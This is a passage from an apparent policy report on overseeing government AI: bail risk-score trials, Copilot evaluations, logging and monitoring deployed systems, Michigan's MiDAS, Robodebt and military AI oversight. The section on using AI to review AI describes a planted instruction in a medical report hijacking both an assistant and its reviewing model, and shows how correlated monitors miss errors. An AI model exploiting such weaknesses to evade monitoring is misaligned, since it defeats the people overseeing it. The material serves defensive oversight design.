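Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may not have separated risky people from safe ones very well, since people with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Bail may also have prevented little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under bail. For the other 95%, even a perfect prediction would not have helped the commissioner prevent misconduct.

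### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To judge whether a bail decision was right, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this for people who had to post bail. If someone stays in jail and commits no crime, the bail may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study also determine which outcomes the data contain. It affects any tool that advises on detention, deportation or refusing a benefit.

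Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomization to get around part of the problem. Let *S* be the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows *S*, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. The table shows how many of these people received signature bonds, and the rest had to post bail unnecessarily. So the share of unnecessary bail decisions was *S* − 52.4% without the score and *S* − 53.1% with it. Subtracting one from the other removes *S* and leaves a fall of 0.7 percentage points.

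Signature bonds followed by a new crime also fell, by 1.1 points. In total, the judge's errors fell by slightly less than 2 points, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant change and call their estimates relatively precise. Still, the raw counts are consistent with either a useful improvement or a real deterioration, and the analysis used only about 40% of the cases the trial enrolled.

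The method assumes that the score affects people's behavior only through the judge's decision. According to the final report, prosecutors and defense lawyers could also see the score. If a lawyer told a client about a bad score and the client behaved differently as a result, the calculation would be slightly off.

The score alone is harder to evaluate because the formula did not decide any case in the trial. In 195 of the cases decided without the score, the formula recommended bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so researchers could see what happened next. In another 89, the judge required bail against the formula's recommendation, so the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers calculated the formula's best and worst possible results in such cases, and used the other half of the trial to narrow the range.

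| Decision-maker | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The baseline |
| Judge with the score | No significant change in errors |
| Score alone | More unnecessary bail; generally no significant difference in missed offenses |

The formula was harsher than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see the score, the formula recommended bail 36% of the time, while the judge required it 25% of the time. Which is better depends on how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a missed offense. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried treating an unnecessary bail decision as anywhere from one hundredth to 100 times as bad as a missed offense, and never found clear evidence in favor of the formula. For violent crime, the judge did better when an unnecessary bail decision counted at least about a third as much as a missed offense.

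They also used Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, to decide the same cases. Its decisions, too, were harsher than the judge's and included more errors overall. This is weak evidence about today's systems because the model is old and received only 12 facts about each person, while the judge could read the police account and listen to the lawyers. But researchers can still test a new system on an old trial's records without using it to decide anyone's case.

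### The same score in Utah

The team ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests from that trial. Utah judges made their first decision from files alone, with no hearing and no lawyers. They were harsher than the score, whereas the Dane County judge had been more lenient. Judges released 24% of people without cash bail when they saw the score and 18% when they did not. The paper's tables imply that about 17% of people whose judges saw the score were arrested again within two years, compared with about 16% of those whose judges did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

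The same tool had little effect on the number of bail decisions in one place and a clear effect in another. The effect probably depends on what officials did before they had the tool and what else they know about the case. A high-stakes agency should be careful about adopting or rejecting a tool based on a trial done elsewhere.

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to argue that risk scores predict the wrong thing. A score predicts what a person will do if the judge imposes no bail, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people will offend with or without bail, and others won't offend in either case. Bail could prevent a third group from offending and cause a fourth group to offend, for example because they lose their jobs while in jail. Two people with the same risk score can belong to different groups. The same objection applies to tools that predict who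 will skip an immigration hearing or underpay tax, if the agency hasn't checked that its response changes anything.

### Microsoft Copilot in the UK civil service

From October to December 2024, about 20,000 UK government employees tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 12 organizations, including the Home Office and the departments responsible for justice, tax and benefits. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which the technology secretary presented as a significant productivity gain, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. The government called the methodology robust in a written statement, *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025).

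The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), describes a pilot with 1,000 licenses, about 70% given to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. Users kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

The evaluators counted time as lost if the user threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. Suppose someone spends 10 minutes getting a summary from Copilot, discards it, and estimates that writing one by hand would have taken 30 minutes. Subtracting the first time from the second gives a saving of 20 minutes, but the department's method gives a loss of 10.

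Even with this correction, the evaluators found small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, although scheduling and making images took longer. About 72% of those who returned diaries were satisfied. But they found no evidence that the saved time had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licenses had not noticed an improvement.

This does not show that Copilot failed to raise productivity, because the evaluators spoke to only six colleagues without licenses and most people who received a license never returned a usable diary. The department describes part of the design as evidence without a counterfactual, so that part could not show what would have happened without the tool. The department's usage data do give a reason to doubt large time savings. Staff averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. If staff elsewhere used it as rarely, each action would have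 to save about 23 minutes to produce the government's headline figure for time saved.

The Department for Work and Pensions used a comparison survey and statistical modeling to evaluate its trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 3,549 staff (*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026). The average saving was 19 minutes a day (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). The trial excluded frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, so it provides little evidence about the employees whose work most directly affects claimants.

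Whether each result was favorable depended largely on what the evaluators chose to measure. Time saved may be a reasonable outcome for deciding whether to buy office software, and nine of the 12 organizations kept their licenses, according to Microsoft, which sells them. But a time study would also record a success if an official saved 26 minutes by no longer reading the case file. For a tool that helps decide asylum claims or tax penalties, the main outcome should be whether the decisions are correct.

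### Experiments on people who cannot refuse

The Department for Business and Trade asked its staff for consent before using their data, but people under arrest have no comparable choice. The design of both bail trials relied on defendants not knowing whether the judge had received the score.

In the Dane County trial, an odd or even case number determined whether the commissioner saw a defendant's risk score. Among defendants rated 5 for risk of a new crime, 13 more in every 100 had to post cash bail when the commissioner saw the score. It seems unfair for an arbitrary digit to affect whether someone has to pay to leave jail. People who are arrested or claim benefits are also often poor, and agencies could come to treat them as convenient research subjects.

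US law permits some experiments on people without their consent. The federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, normally require consent, but a review board can waive it if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. The rules exempt some federal studies of public benefit programs. Harvard's review board approved the Dane County trial. Courts have also let states test a policy in some places before others. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to work rules that New York was testing on welfare recipients in selected districts. A trial still can't remove the hearing, reasons or appeal that the law guarantees.

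Defenders of these trials usually argue that an agency that introduces an untested tool for everyone is also experimenting on people, but without a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. If Dane County had adopted the score for all defendants in 2017, twice as many people would have been affected, and the county might have credited the score for any later fall in crime. Individual cases would not have corrected that mistake. PBS Wisconsin described a "close call" bail decision in which a commissioner followed the score's recommendation and released a man. Two months later he had come to court and stayed out of trouble, so the recommendation looked right, but a little over two months after that he broke his promise to return.

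This defense of a trial applies when the agency would otherwise introduce the tool everywhere. It does not justify a trial when the agency could leave the tool unused or already has good evidence that the tool is harmful. A trial also cannot make an unlawful purpose lawful. Random assignment is easiest to defend when informed people honestly disagree about whether the tool helps and the agency can quickly reverse a bad decision. For deportations or the use of force, an agency should first run the tool without showing its advice to decision-makers, and show them the advice only if reviewers find that it would have improved decisions.

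The agency also needs a plan for the time between the trial's last case and its result. Dane County stopped randomizing at the end of 2019 and began providing the score for every eligible defendant in custody on January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final report, which found no benefit, came four years later. The county could have withheld the score in half of the cases until then, which would also have given researchers more data on violent crime.

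## Deployed behaviour: what logs, samples and complaints can show

After a trial ends, an agency may use the tool for years, on kinds of cases the trial never included and with models built after it. To find out how the tool and its users behave then, someone has to examine records of real use. M-25-21 tells agencies to monitor high-impact systems, but there is no agreed method. CAISI held three workshops on the subject in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. It lists problems and open questions but does not set a standard.

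### What a log has to contain

Suppose the hypothetical benefits assistant puts a claim in the fraud queue, a caseworker agrees, and the payments stop. The claimant complains a year later. To reconstruct the decision, a reviewer needs these records:

| Record | What a reviewer can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the supplier had just changed the model |
| The agency's standing instructions to the model | Whether the agency had told it to be stricter |
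| Input, including every document the model read | Whether evidence was missing, or a document contained a planted instruction |
| Output | What the caseworker saw |
| Tool actions, such as searches and queue changes | Whether the assistant opened files unrelated to the claim |
| The official's identity, with times | Who decided, and how long they spent on it |
| Whether the official accepted, changed or rejected the advice, and why | Whether anyone exercised judgment |

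The agency has to store the output itself, because running the old input again may not reproduce what the caseworker read.

These records often end up in different places. The supplier may log the request, while the case-management system records the decision and the network records the official's login. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. Putting the same case number on every entry solves much of the problem, if the agency sets this up before launch. The office whose work the log records should not be able to edit or delete entries.

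Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can give an investigator a lead, but it may leave out what caused the answer, so the record of what the system did is better evidence.

### Random review and automated flagging

Suppose officials make a million requests in a year and 100 of them are abuses, such as a caseworker looking up a former partner. An automated detector catches 95% of abuses and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. It will flag 95 abuses and about 10,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 is a real abuse. A reviewer who has dismissed a long run of false alarms may dismiss a real abuse too.

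Reading requests at random takes even longer. A reviewer would need to read about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one abuse, by the calculation used earlier for clean test results. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. Reading every request the detector flagged would take about 840 hours and find 95 abuses.

Random review is better for measuring common errors. If 5% of the assistant's summaries leave out something important, a random sample of 400 will estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Random review can also find problems that nobody thought to build a detector for.

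In risk-based sampling, reviewers read more of the requests that are most likely to be abusive. Say 50,000 of the million requests are searches for people outside the official's own caseload, and 60 of the 100 abuses are among them. Reviewers would need to read about 2,500 of these searches, instead of 30,000 requests, for a 95% chance of finding at least one abuse. But the other 40 abuses are in the remaining 950,000 requests, and officials who learn what reviewers look for can avoid making requests that fit the pattern. The agency should therefore also keep reading a small random sample of all requests.

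Two-stage review reduces the false alarms. After the detector flags a request, a slower check might compare it with the official's assignments and recent cases. If this check keeps 90% of the real abuses and clears 95% of the false alarms, investigators would have about 85 abuses and 500 false alarms to read, so about one in seven cases would be real. The second check would miss about ten abuses that the detector had caught. It would clear fewer false alarms if it tended to make the same mistakes as the detector.

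The agency cannot confirm from real logs that the detector catches 95% of abuses, because the five it missed are hidden among about 990,000 unflagged requests. The agency can instead plant realistic fake abuses and count how many the detector flags. If the detector flags 95 out of 100, its true detection rate for abuses of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%.

### Tracking drift

Drift is a gradual change in how a system performs, caused by changes in the model, the cases or the users. It is hard to track by measuring the error rate every month because, according to Rao and colleagues, the correct answers needed for comparison often arrive late, cost a lot to produce or never become available. For example, an agency may not learn that it wrongly stopped someone's benefits until an appeal ends.

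In the meantime it can track simpler figures. If the assistant normally sends 4% of claims to the fraud queue, a week with 20,000 claims should produce about 800 referrals, and chance alone will rarely move that number by more than about 80. A week with 900 referrals needs an explanation, such as a rise in fraud or a change the supplier made to the model. Rerunning a fixed set of old claims helps to tell these apart, because a different result on the same claims would point to the model. An agency that tracks 50 such figures every week with an equally strict threshold should expect about seven false alarms a year.

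Advance notice of changes would make this easier. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a standard clause for buying language models. Suppliers would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and would have seven days to report a change they find has weakened its safeguards or made its outputs less truthful (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The clause would not cover a model built into a common product such as a word processor, so an agency might get no warning of changes to the assistant its staff use most. GSA took comments on the draft until August 3 (General Services Administration, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

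### What override rates mean

An official overrides the tool by rejecting or changing its advice. If the override rate falls from 20% to 5%, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its advice.

To interpret the override rate, the agency needs to know how often officials would have disagreed with the advice without seeing it. In the Dane County trial, the judge departed from the recommendation in about 25% of cases after seeing it and in about 30% without seeing it. The advice had therefore changed some decisions, which the override rate alone would not show. An agency could get the same comparison by running the system for a period before launch without showing officials its advice.

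Timestamps in the log can also show when an official has not read a file, as when a caseworker approves a fraud referral eight seconds after opening 40 pages. To test more directly whether officials check the advice they receive, the agency can insert fictional claims with deliberately wrong advice and count how many officials catch the mistake.

Managers should not turn the override rate into a target. Staff who need to reach a 10% rate can reword one summary in ten without reading any of them more carefully. Participants in the CAISI workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being informative once people have a reason to aim for it.

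### Incident reports

Staff and members of the public can also report cases where the system caused harm or nearly did. One good report can reveal a kind of failure that no detector covers, and investigators can then search the logs for similar cases.

The number of reports is much less useful. An office that files no reports may have no problems, or its staff may not know where to send reports. Workshop participants told CAISI that they were unsure where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to a security flaw, and that organizations have little incentive to report at all. Some harms are also invisible in any single case. If the assistant delayed every claim from one clinic by a week, no claimant would have reason to suspect the software, and only someone comparing clinics would notice the delay.

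### Michigan's reversed fraud findings

Complaints and appeals come from the people a system affects, so they can expose errors that officials have not noticed. Two older systems that did not use language models show how far an agency can rely on complaints and appeals.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer program called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment claims and assess penalties. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found appeals upheld the accusation only 8% of the time.

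People with good evidence have more reason to appeal, so those who appeal are not a random sample. The state later reviewed the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator, or about 70% overall (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The appeals overstated the error rate but did reveal a serious problem. The often-quoted figure of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

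Appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud cases from the period. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, and many therefore could not appeal in time. A low number of appeals can be a sign that people were not properly notified.

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency, reviewing its own work, said most claimants whose cases were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It still had to refund more than $20.8 million.

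The investigators probably made so many errors because they repeated the computer's mistake of relying on averaged wages. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as if the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits.

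Michigan could have estimated the error rate of its computer decisions within weeks of launch by carefully reviewing a random sample of 100. With a true error rate of 85%, the estimate would have been accurate to within about seven percentage points. Instead, the program kept deciding fraud cases without staff involvement for almost two years.

### Robodebt's tribunal losses

Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging to claim that welfare recipients owed the government money. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across fortnights, and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. A student who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, would average $500 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having hidden $500 in every fortnight for which she claimed, and she would have to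 disprove it.

Recipients could challenge a debt before a tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) summarizes a royal commission's finding that, between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, in which a minister discusses the findings, puts the adverse decisions at 424. On either count, the government lost nearly four out of five decisions on averaging.

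The department responsible kept using the method and appealed none of those losses. First-tier decisions were unpublished, but the public could probably have read a decision on appeal. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena." The department did not tell the tribunal about the adverse rulings in later cases, and nobody told the department's secretary about them.

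The volume of cases made the pattern easier to ignore. The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person, although the branch had other work. If the 431 decisions were spread evenly, they would make up roughly one in 200 of all decisions. A random sample of a few hundred would then have contained only one or two. A clerk who tagged each loss with its legal ground and counted the tags every month would have found the pattern quickly.

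But the department's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and a tribunal member explained in March 2017 why it was unlawful. The scheme still ran until June 2020, and The New Daily reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Better logs would not have helped unless someone outside the department had seen the losses and could make it respond.

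Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems, and the tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Kyrou believes that, under these rules, the tribunal would have acted by March 2017, but that depends on its leaders noticing the pattern. The rules also do not regulate automated decisions. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to regulate them.

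### Who holds the data

Any of these reviews can fail if nobody kept the records. Suppliers with zero-retention contracts have no stored requests to search for misuse. A supplier may see even less when the agency runs the model on a closed network. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deployed them.

GSA's draft clause would limit what suppliers of language models to civilian agencies can see. According to Letson and colleagues, the government would own all inputs and outputs, and technical controls would prevent the supplier's staff from viewing them. The supplier's audit logs would have to track processing without recording the data, and the supplier would delete government data when the contract ended.

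These terms would protect claimants from a company that might read or reuse their files. They would also mean that a supplier's log could record the time of a request but not whose file the official asked about. Only the agency could hold the full record, but the clause imposes its duties on suppliers, so an agency would need its own rule to store the content. The draft gives the agency the right to export data in open formats, which it should use before the supplier deletes anything.

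Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep logs. A hundred pages of plain text take up about 300 kilobytes, so a million requests of that length would fit on a single laptop drive. Reviewing and protecting the logs costs much more.

### Whether logs count as public records

US law requires agencies to preserve federal records and destroy them only on an approved schedule. The National Archives advised in August 2026 that an audit trail kept inside an AI system is not automatically a federal record, but becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. Information that an outside AI platform passively stores is not necessarily a record either.

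Logs may never become records if nobody looks at them. A log gains protection once an investigation begins, but the agency may have deleted it before anyone had a reason to investigate.

Agencies may not keep even the logs that qualify as records for long. They can destroy records needed for less than 180 days once they no longer need them, and can destroy an intermediate record once they have created the document it was for. Michigan's review in 2016 and 2017 went back to decisions from 2013. A federal agency that looked back as far at decisions made with an AI assistant might find the final decisions but not the prompts and draft summaries that led to them. Under the guidance, outputs that an agency saves and uses for official business are likely to be records, which would cover many of the summaries, though each agency makes that judgment for its own materials.

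Other governments have set different rules for what counts as a public record. King County, in Washington State, tells its employees that both prompts and outputs are public records if they relate to county business.

Forethought wants the federal government to log its AI use comprehensively and designate the logs as federal records. Agencies would then have to preserve a log whether or not anyone had used it, though they could still withhold some logs from the public under the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. A sensible version would set a long retention period for logs about decisions on individuals and a short one for routine drafting, so that agencies do not have to secure years of trivial records.

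### Automatic alerts to oversight bodies

Forethought also proposes that software should flag suspicious AI behaviour and send alerts to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the court that approves national security surveillance. Robodebt is a good argument for sending alerts outside the agency, because the officials who knew about the tribunal losses had reasons to keep them quiet.

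The arithmetic above is an argument against sending unfiltered alerts to a congressional committee or a surveillance court. One agency with a million requests a year would send the committee about 10,000 false alarms, and Congress oversees many agencies. The court's judges mainly rule on applications and would need investigators to follow up on alerts.

An inspector general's staff could review flags first and pass the cases they confirm to the committee. The committee would also be told how many flags there were and how the staff resolved them, so it could tell if an office was dismissing almost all of them. Someone outside the agency should control the detector's settings, because the agency could otherwise raise the threshold until the alerts stopped. The committee could test the whole chain by having a trusted official plant a fake abuse and checking whether an alert arrives. For classified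 systems, the people who receive alerts need clearance to read the logs behind them.

### Privacy and candor

Comprehensive logs create a new risk for the people they describe, because a thief or a vindictive official could misuse them. A benefits log contains medical histories, and a police log may name informants. Much of this information is already in the case files, but a central log puts it in one place and adds a list of everyone officials have been interested in.

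An agency can reduce the risk by storing a reference to each document instead of a copy, as long as it preserves the exact version the model read. It can also encrypt the log, record everyone who opens it and replace names with codes that a separate office can reverse. But Rao and colleagues cite research finding that the times and details of activity can be enough to identify a user without a name.

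Analysts can also study usage without reading individual requests. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, uses a model to summarize conversations and groups similar ones, so that analysts see topics instead of individual users. An agency could use a similar tool to learn that one office mostly uses its assistant to look for reasons to refuse claims. Such tools omit detail to protect privacy, and they cannot show what a user intended. They are also poorly suited to finding rare abuse. If the tool hid every topic with fewer than 1,000 requests, the 100 abuses in a million might never appear. An investigator would still need to open individual logs, preferably after recording a reason that someone else can check.

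Officials may be less candid if they know someone could read their requests. A lawyer might hesitate to ask an AI assistant whether her agency's plan is illegal, even though the public should want her to ask. Others may switch to personal accounts, which the agency does not log. Workshop participants told CAISI that use on personal devices already makes monitoring harder, but nobody there measured how much of that use is caused by monitoring.

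The agency can limit this effect by barring managers from using the logs to rate employees and by deleting exploratory questions early. The personal-convenience exception in the federal records guidance already permits early deletion of some of these questions. But some AI products let users switch off the audit trail, and an official planning an abuse would do so. Recording should therefore be automatic for any request that opens a person's file.

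### Using AI to review AI

At five minutes per request, reading a million requests would take more than 80,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 40 people. Forethought therefore expects other AI systems to do much of the checking. The main objection is that the reviewing model may miss the same things as the model it reviews.

Suppose the benefits assistant omits a key fact from 5% of its summaries. If a reviewing model whose errors are independent of the assistant's misses 10% of those omissions, 0.5% of all summaries will still lack a key fact. If the agency instead uses the same model to review its own summaries and it misses 80% of the omissions, the figure will be 4%, although the agency could still truthfully say that AI had reviewed every summary.

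An attacker who plants an instruction in a medical report might take control of both the assistant and the model that reviews its work, because both read the report. To guard against this, the agency can run a separate check that receives only the assistant's actions, such as moving a case to a different queue, and never the report itself.

A model from another supplier should share fewer of the first model's blind spots, though companies train their models on much of the same text. Giving the reviewer information that the first model lacked, such as the result of the claimant's appeal, helps more. Human reviewers can also repeat a system's errors, and Michigan's investigators misinterpreted quarterly wages in the same way as their computer. To measure how often both models miss the same errors, the agency can randomly choose 300 summaries that both passed and have experienced caseworkers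 compare them with the original files. If the caseworkers find no serious omissions, the true rate among such summaries is probably below 1%.

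## Military and intelligence AI: oversight under secrecy

Secrecy limits who can monitor military and intelligence AI, and the civilian rules mostly do not apply to it. Outside reviewers might check a sample of 300 benefit claims, but to check 300 target files, each reviewer would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission.

### What counts as a national security system

US law defines a national security system mainly by what it does. The category covers computer systems that are used for intelligence, code-breaking, or command of military forces or weapons, or that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. It excludes systems for routine administration, such as payroll. Maven is almost certainly a national security system, so the safeguards in M-25-21 do not apply to it.

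The EU AI Act's exemption for military and national security AI also depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it. If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's use stays exempt.

### The rules since June 2026

From October 2024, the main US rules came from a national security memorandum signed by President Biden, known as NSM-25, and a framework issued with it. The framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It required testing, human oversight and a yearly inventory for high-impact uses. Agencies sent the inventory to the White House, but the public could not read it.

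President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That phrase presumably covers the framework, which the new document does not name. Trump ordered three replacements within 90 days: a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The policy must include reporting requirements and match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate." The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the government has issued the policy or the updated directive. If it has not, agencies no longer have to keep the old inventory, and no new inventory requirement has replaced it.

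OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems have to write the policy. Trump re-established the committee in June and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the national manager for national security systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The NSA is an intelligence agency, so one of the officials overseeing these systems also leads an organization that depends on them.

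The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to adopt AI quickly while ensuring responsible use. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and requires testing and the ability to monitor and correct a system. But it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance while ordering them to speed up adoption, and it gives no new outside body the power to check them.

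The current version of the directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, dates from January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive those reviews if there is an urgent military need.

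Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition affects whether Maven needs senior review. Maven probably does not, because a person orders each strike, even if that person has only minutes to consider the system's advice.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy would leave little time for review, because it aims to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Thirty days is enough to rerun an existing set of tests, but probably not to design and run a demanding new one. AISI, for example, spent five months designing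 the Zero Energy network.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies whose models qualify can volunteer to let the government examine them for up to 30 days before the companies give them to other trusted partners. This could warn the NSA that a model is good at breaking into networks, but it is not designed to measure whether the model overlooks a school when it ranks targets.

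Congress has mostly asked for reports. The defense authorization act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about waivers of directive 3000.09. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing AI models by mid-2027. The intelligence authorization act for 2026, passed as part of the same law, extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that they run on classified networks. Negotiators were apparently still working on the defense act for 2027 in early December 2026.

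Readers looking for the newest official documents may need to search for "super intelligence". An executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### One targeting system and the people who check it

Several groups of people can examine a system like Maven, and few of them can switch it off.

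| Who checks | What they can see | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's and program's testers | The software, and whatever data the military shares | They can delay a release, but they usually answer to people who want it |
| Operational test office | Classified tests with real users | It can reject the test plan for a major program, but cannot ban a system |
| Military lawyers | A weapon's design, or the file on one target | They advise, and the commander decides |
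| Commanders | The recommendation and the intelligence behind it | Yes, for a strike or within their own command |
| Inspector general | Most records, unless the defense secretary blocks the inquiry | No |
| Congressional committees | What the Pentagon shows them or they can compel | Yes, by passing a law or withholding money |

Officials running a military AI program see more of it than anyone else, but they may not know what happens after deployment. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may only mean that those teams had looked for them. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reports. Some projects were at an early stage, and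 ten selected projects cannot show how common these gaps are.

Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026. Outsiders can tell from this total that the Pentagon keeps an internal list, but not which systems are on it or what safeguards those systems have.

The office that promotes the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that more collaboration would have helped them with problems while the council was not meeting. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried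 them out by October 22.

#### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the people buying weapons would not be the only judges of whether the weapons worked. The office oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. For major weapons programs, the director must approve the test plan. The military cannot move to full production until Congress has received the director's report, but the Pentagon can still buy a weapon after a damning report.

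In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. With half the staff, the office cannot observe as many tests as before unless each test takes less work, and it must compete with other employers for the specialists needed to evaluate AI.

Software can also avoid the strictest requirement, the legal bar on full production. The Pentagon has a separate path for buying software quickly, and by default programs on that path do not count as major weapons programs. The test office can still choose to oversee them, but the bar doesn't apply. It would suit software poorly anyway, because a supplier can update software every week and never reaches a single moment of full production.

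GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully follow good practices such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' feedback throughout. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations. These testing practices suit AI well because testers who arrive after the design is fixed may find that nobody kept the logs needed to explain a failure.

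The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons may bring the people who test the weapons closer to those who buy them. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. A Senate committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would create a similar command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support for the command looked tenuous in early December, according to the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

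The project's leaders want competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a better standard than a supplier's claims, and commanders would quickly learn which drones fail under jamming. But combat is a poor place to find out how often a system misidentifies civilians, because the people who could report the mistake may be dead, and a unit that counts destroyed targets may record it as a success.

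#### Lawyers and commanders

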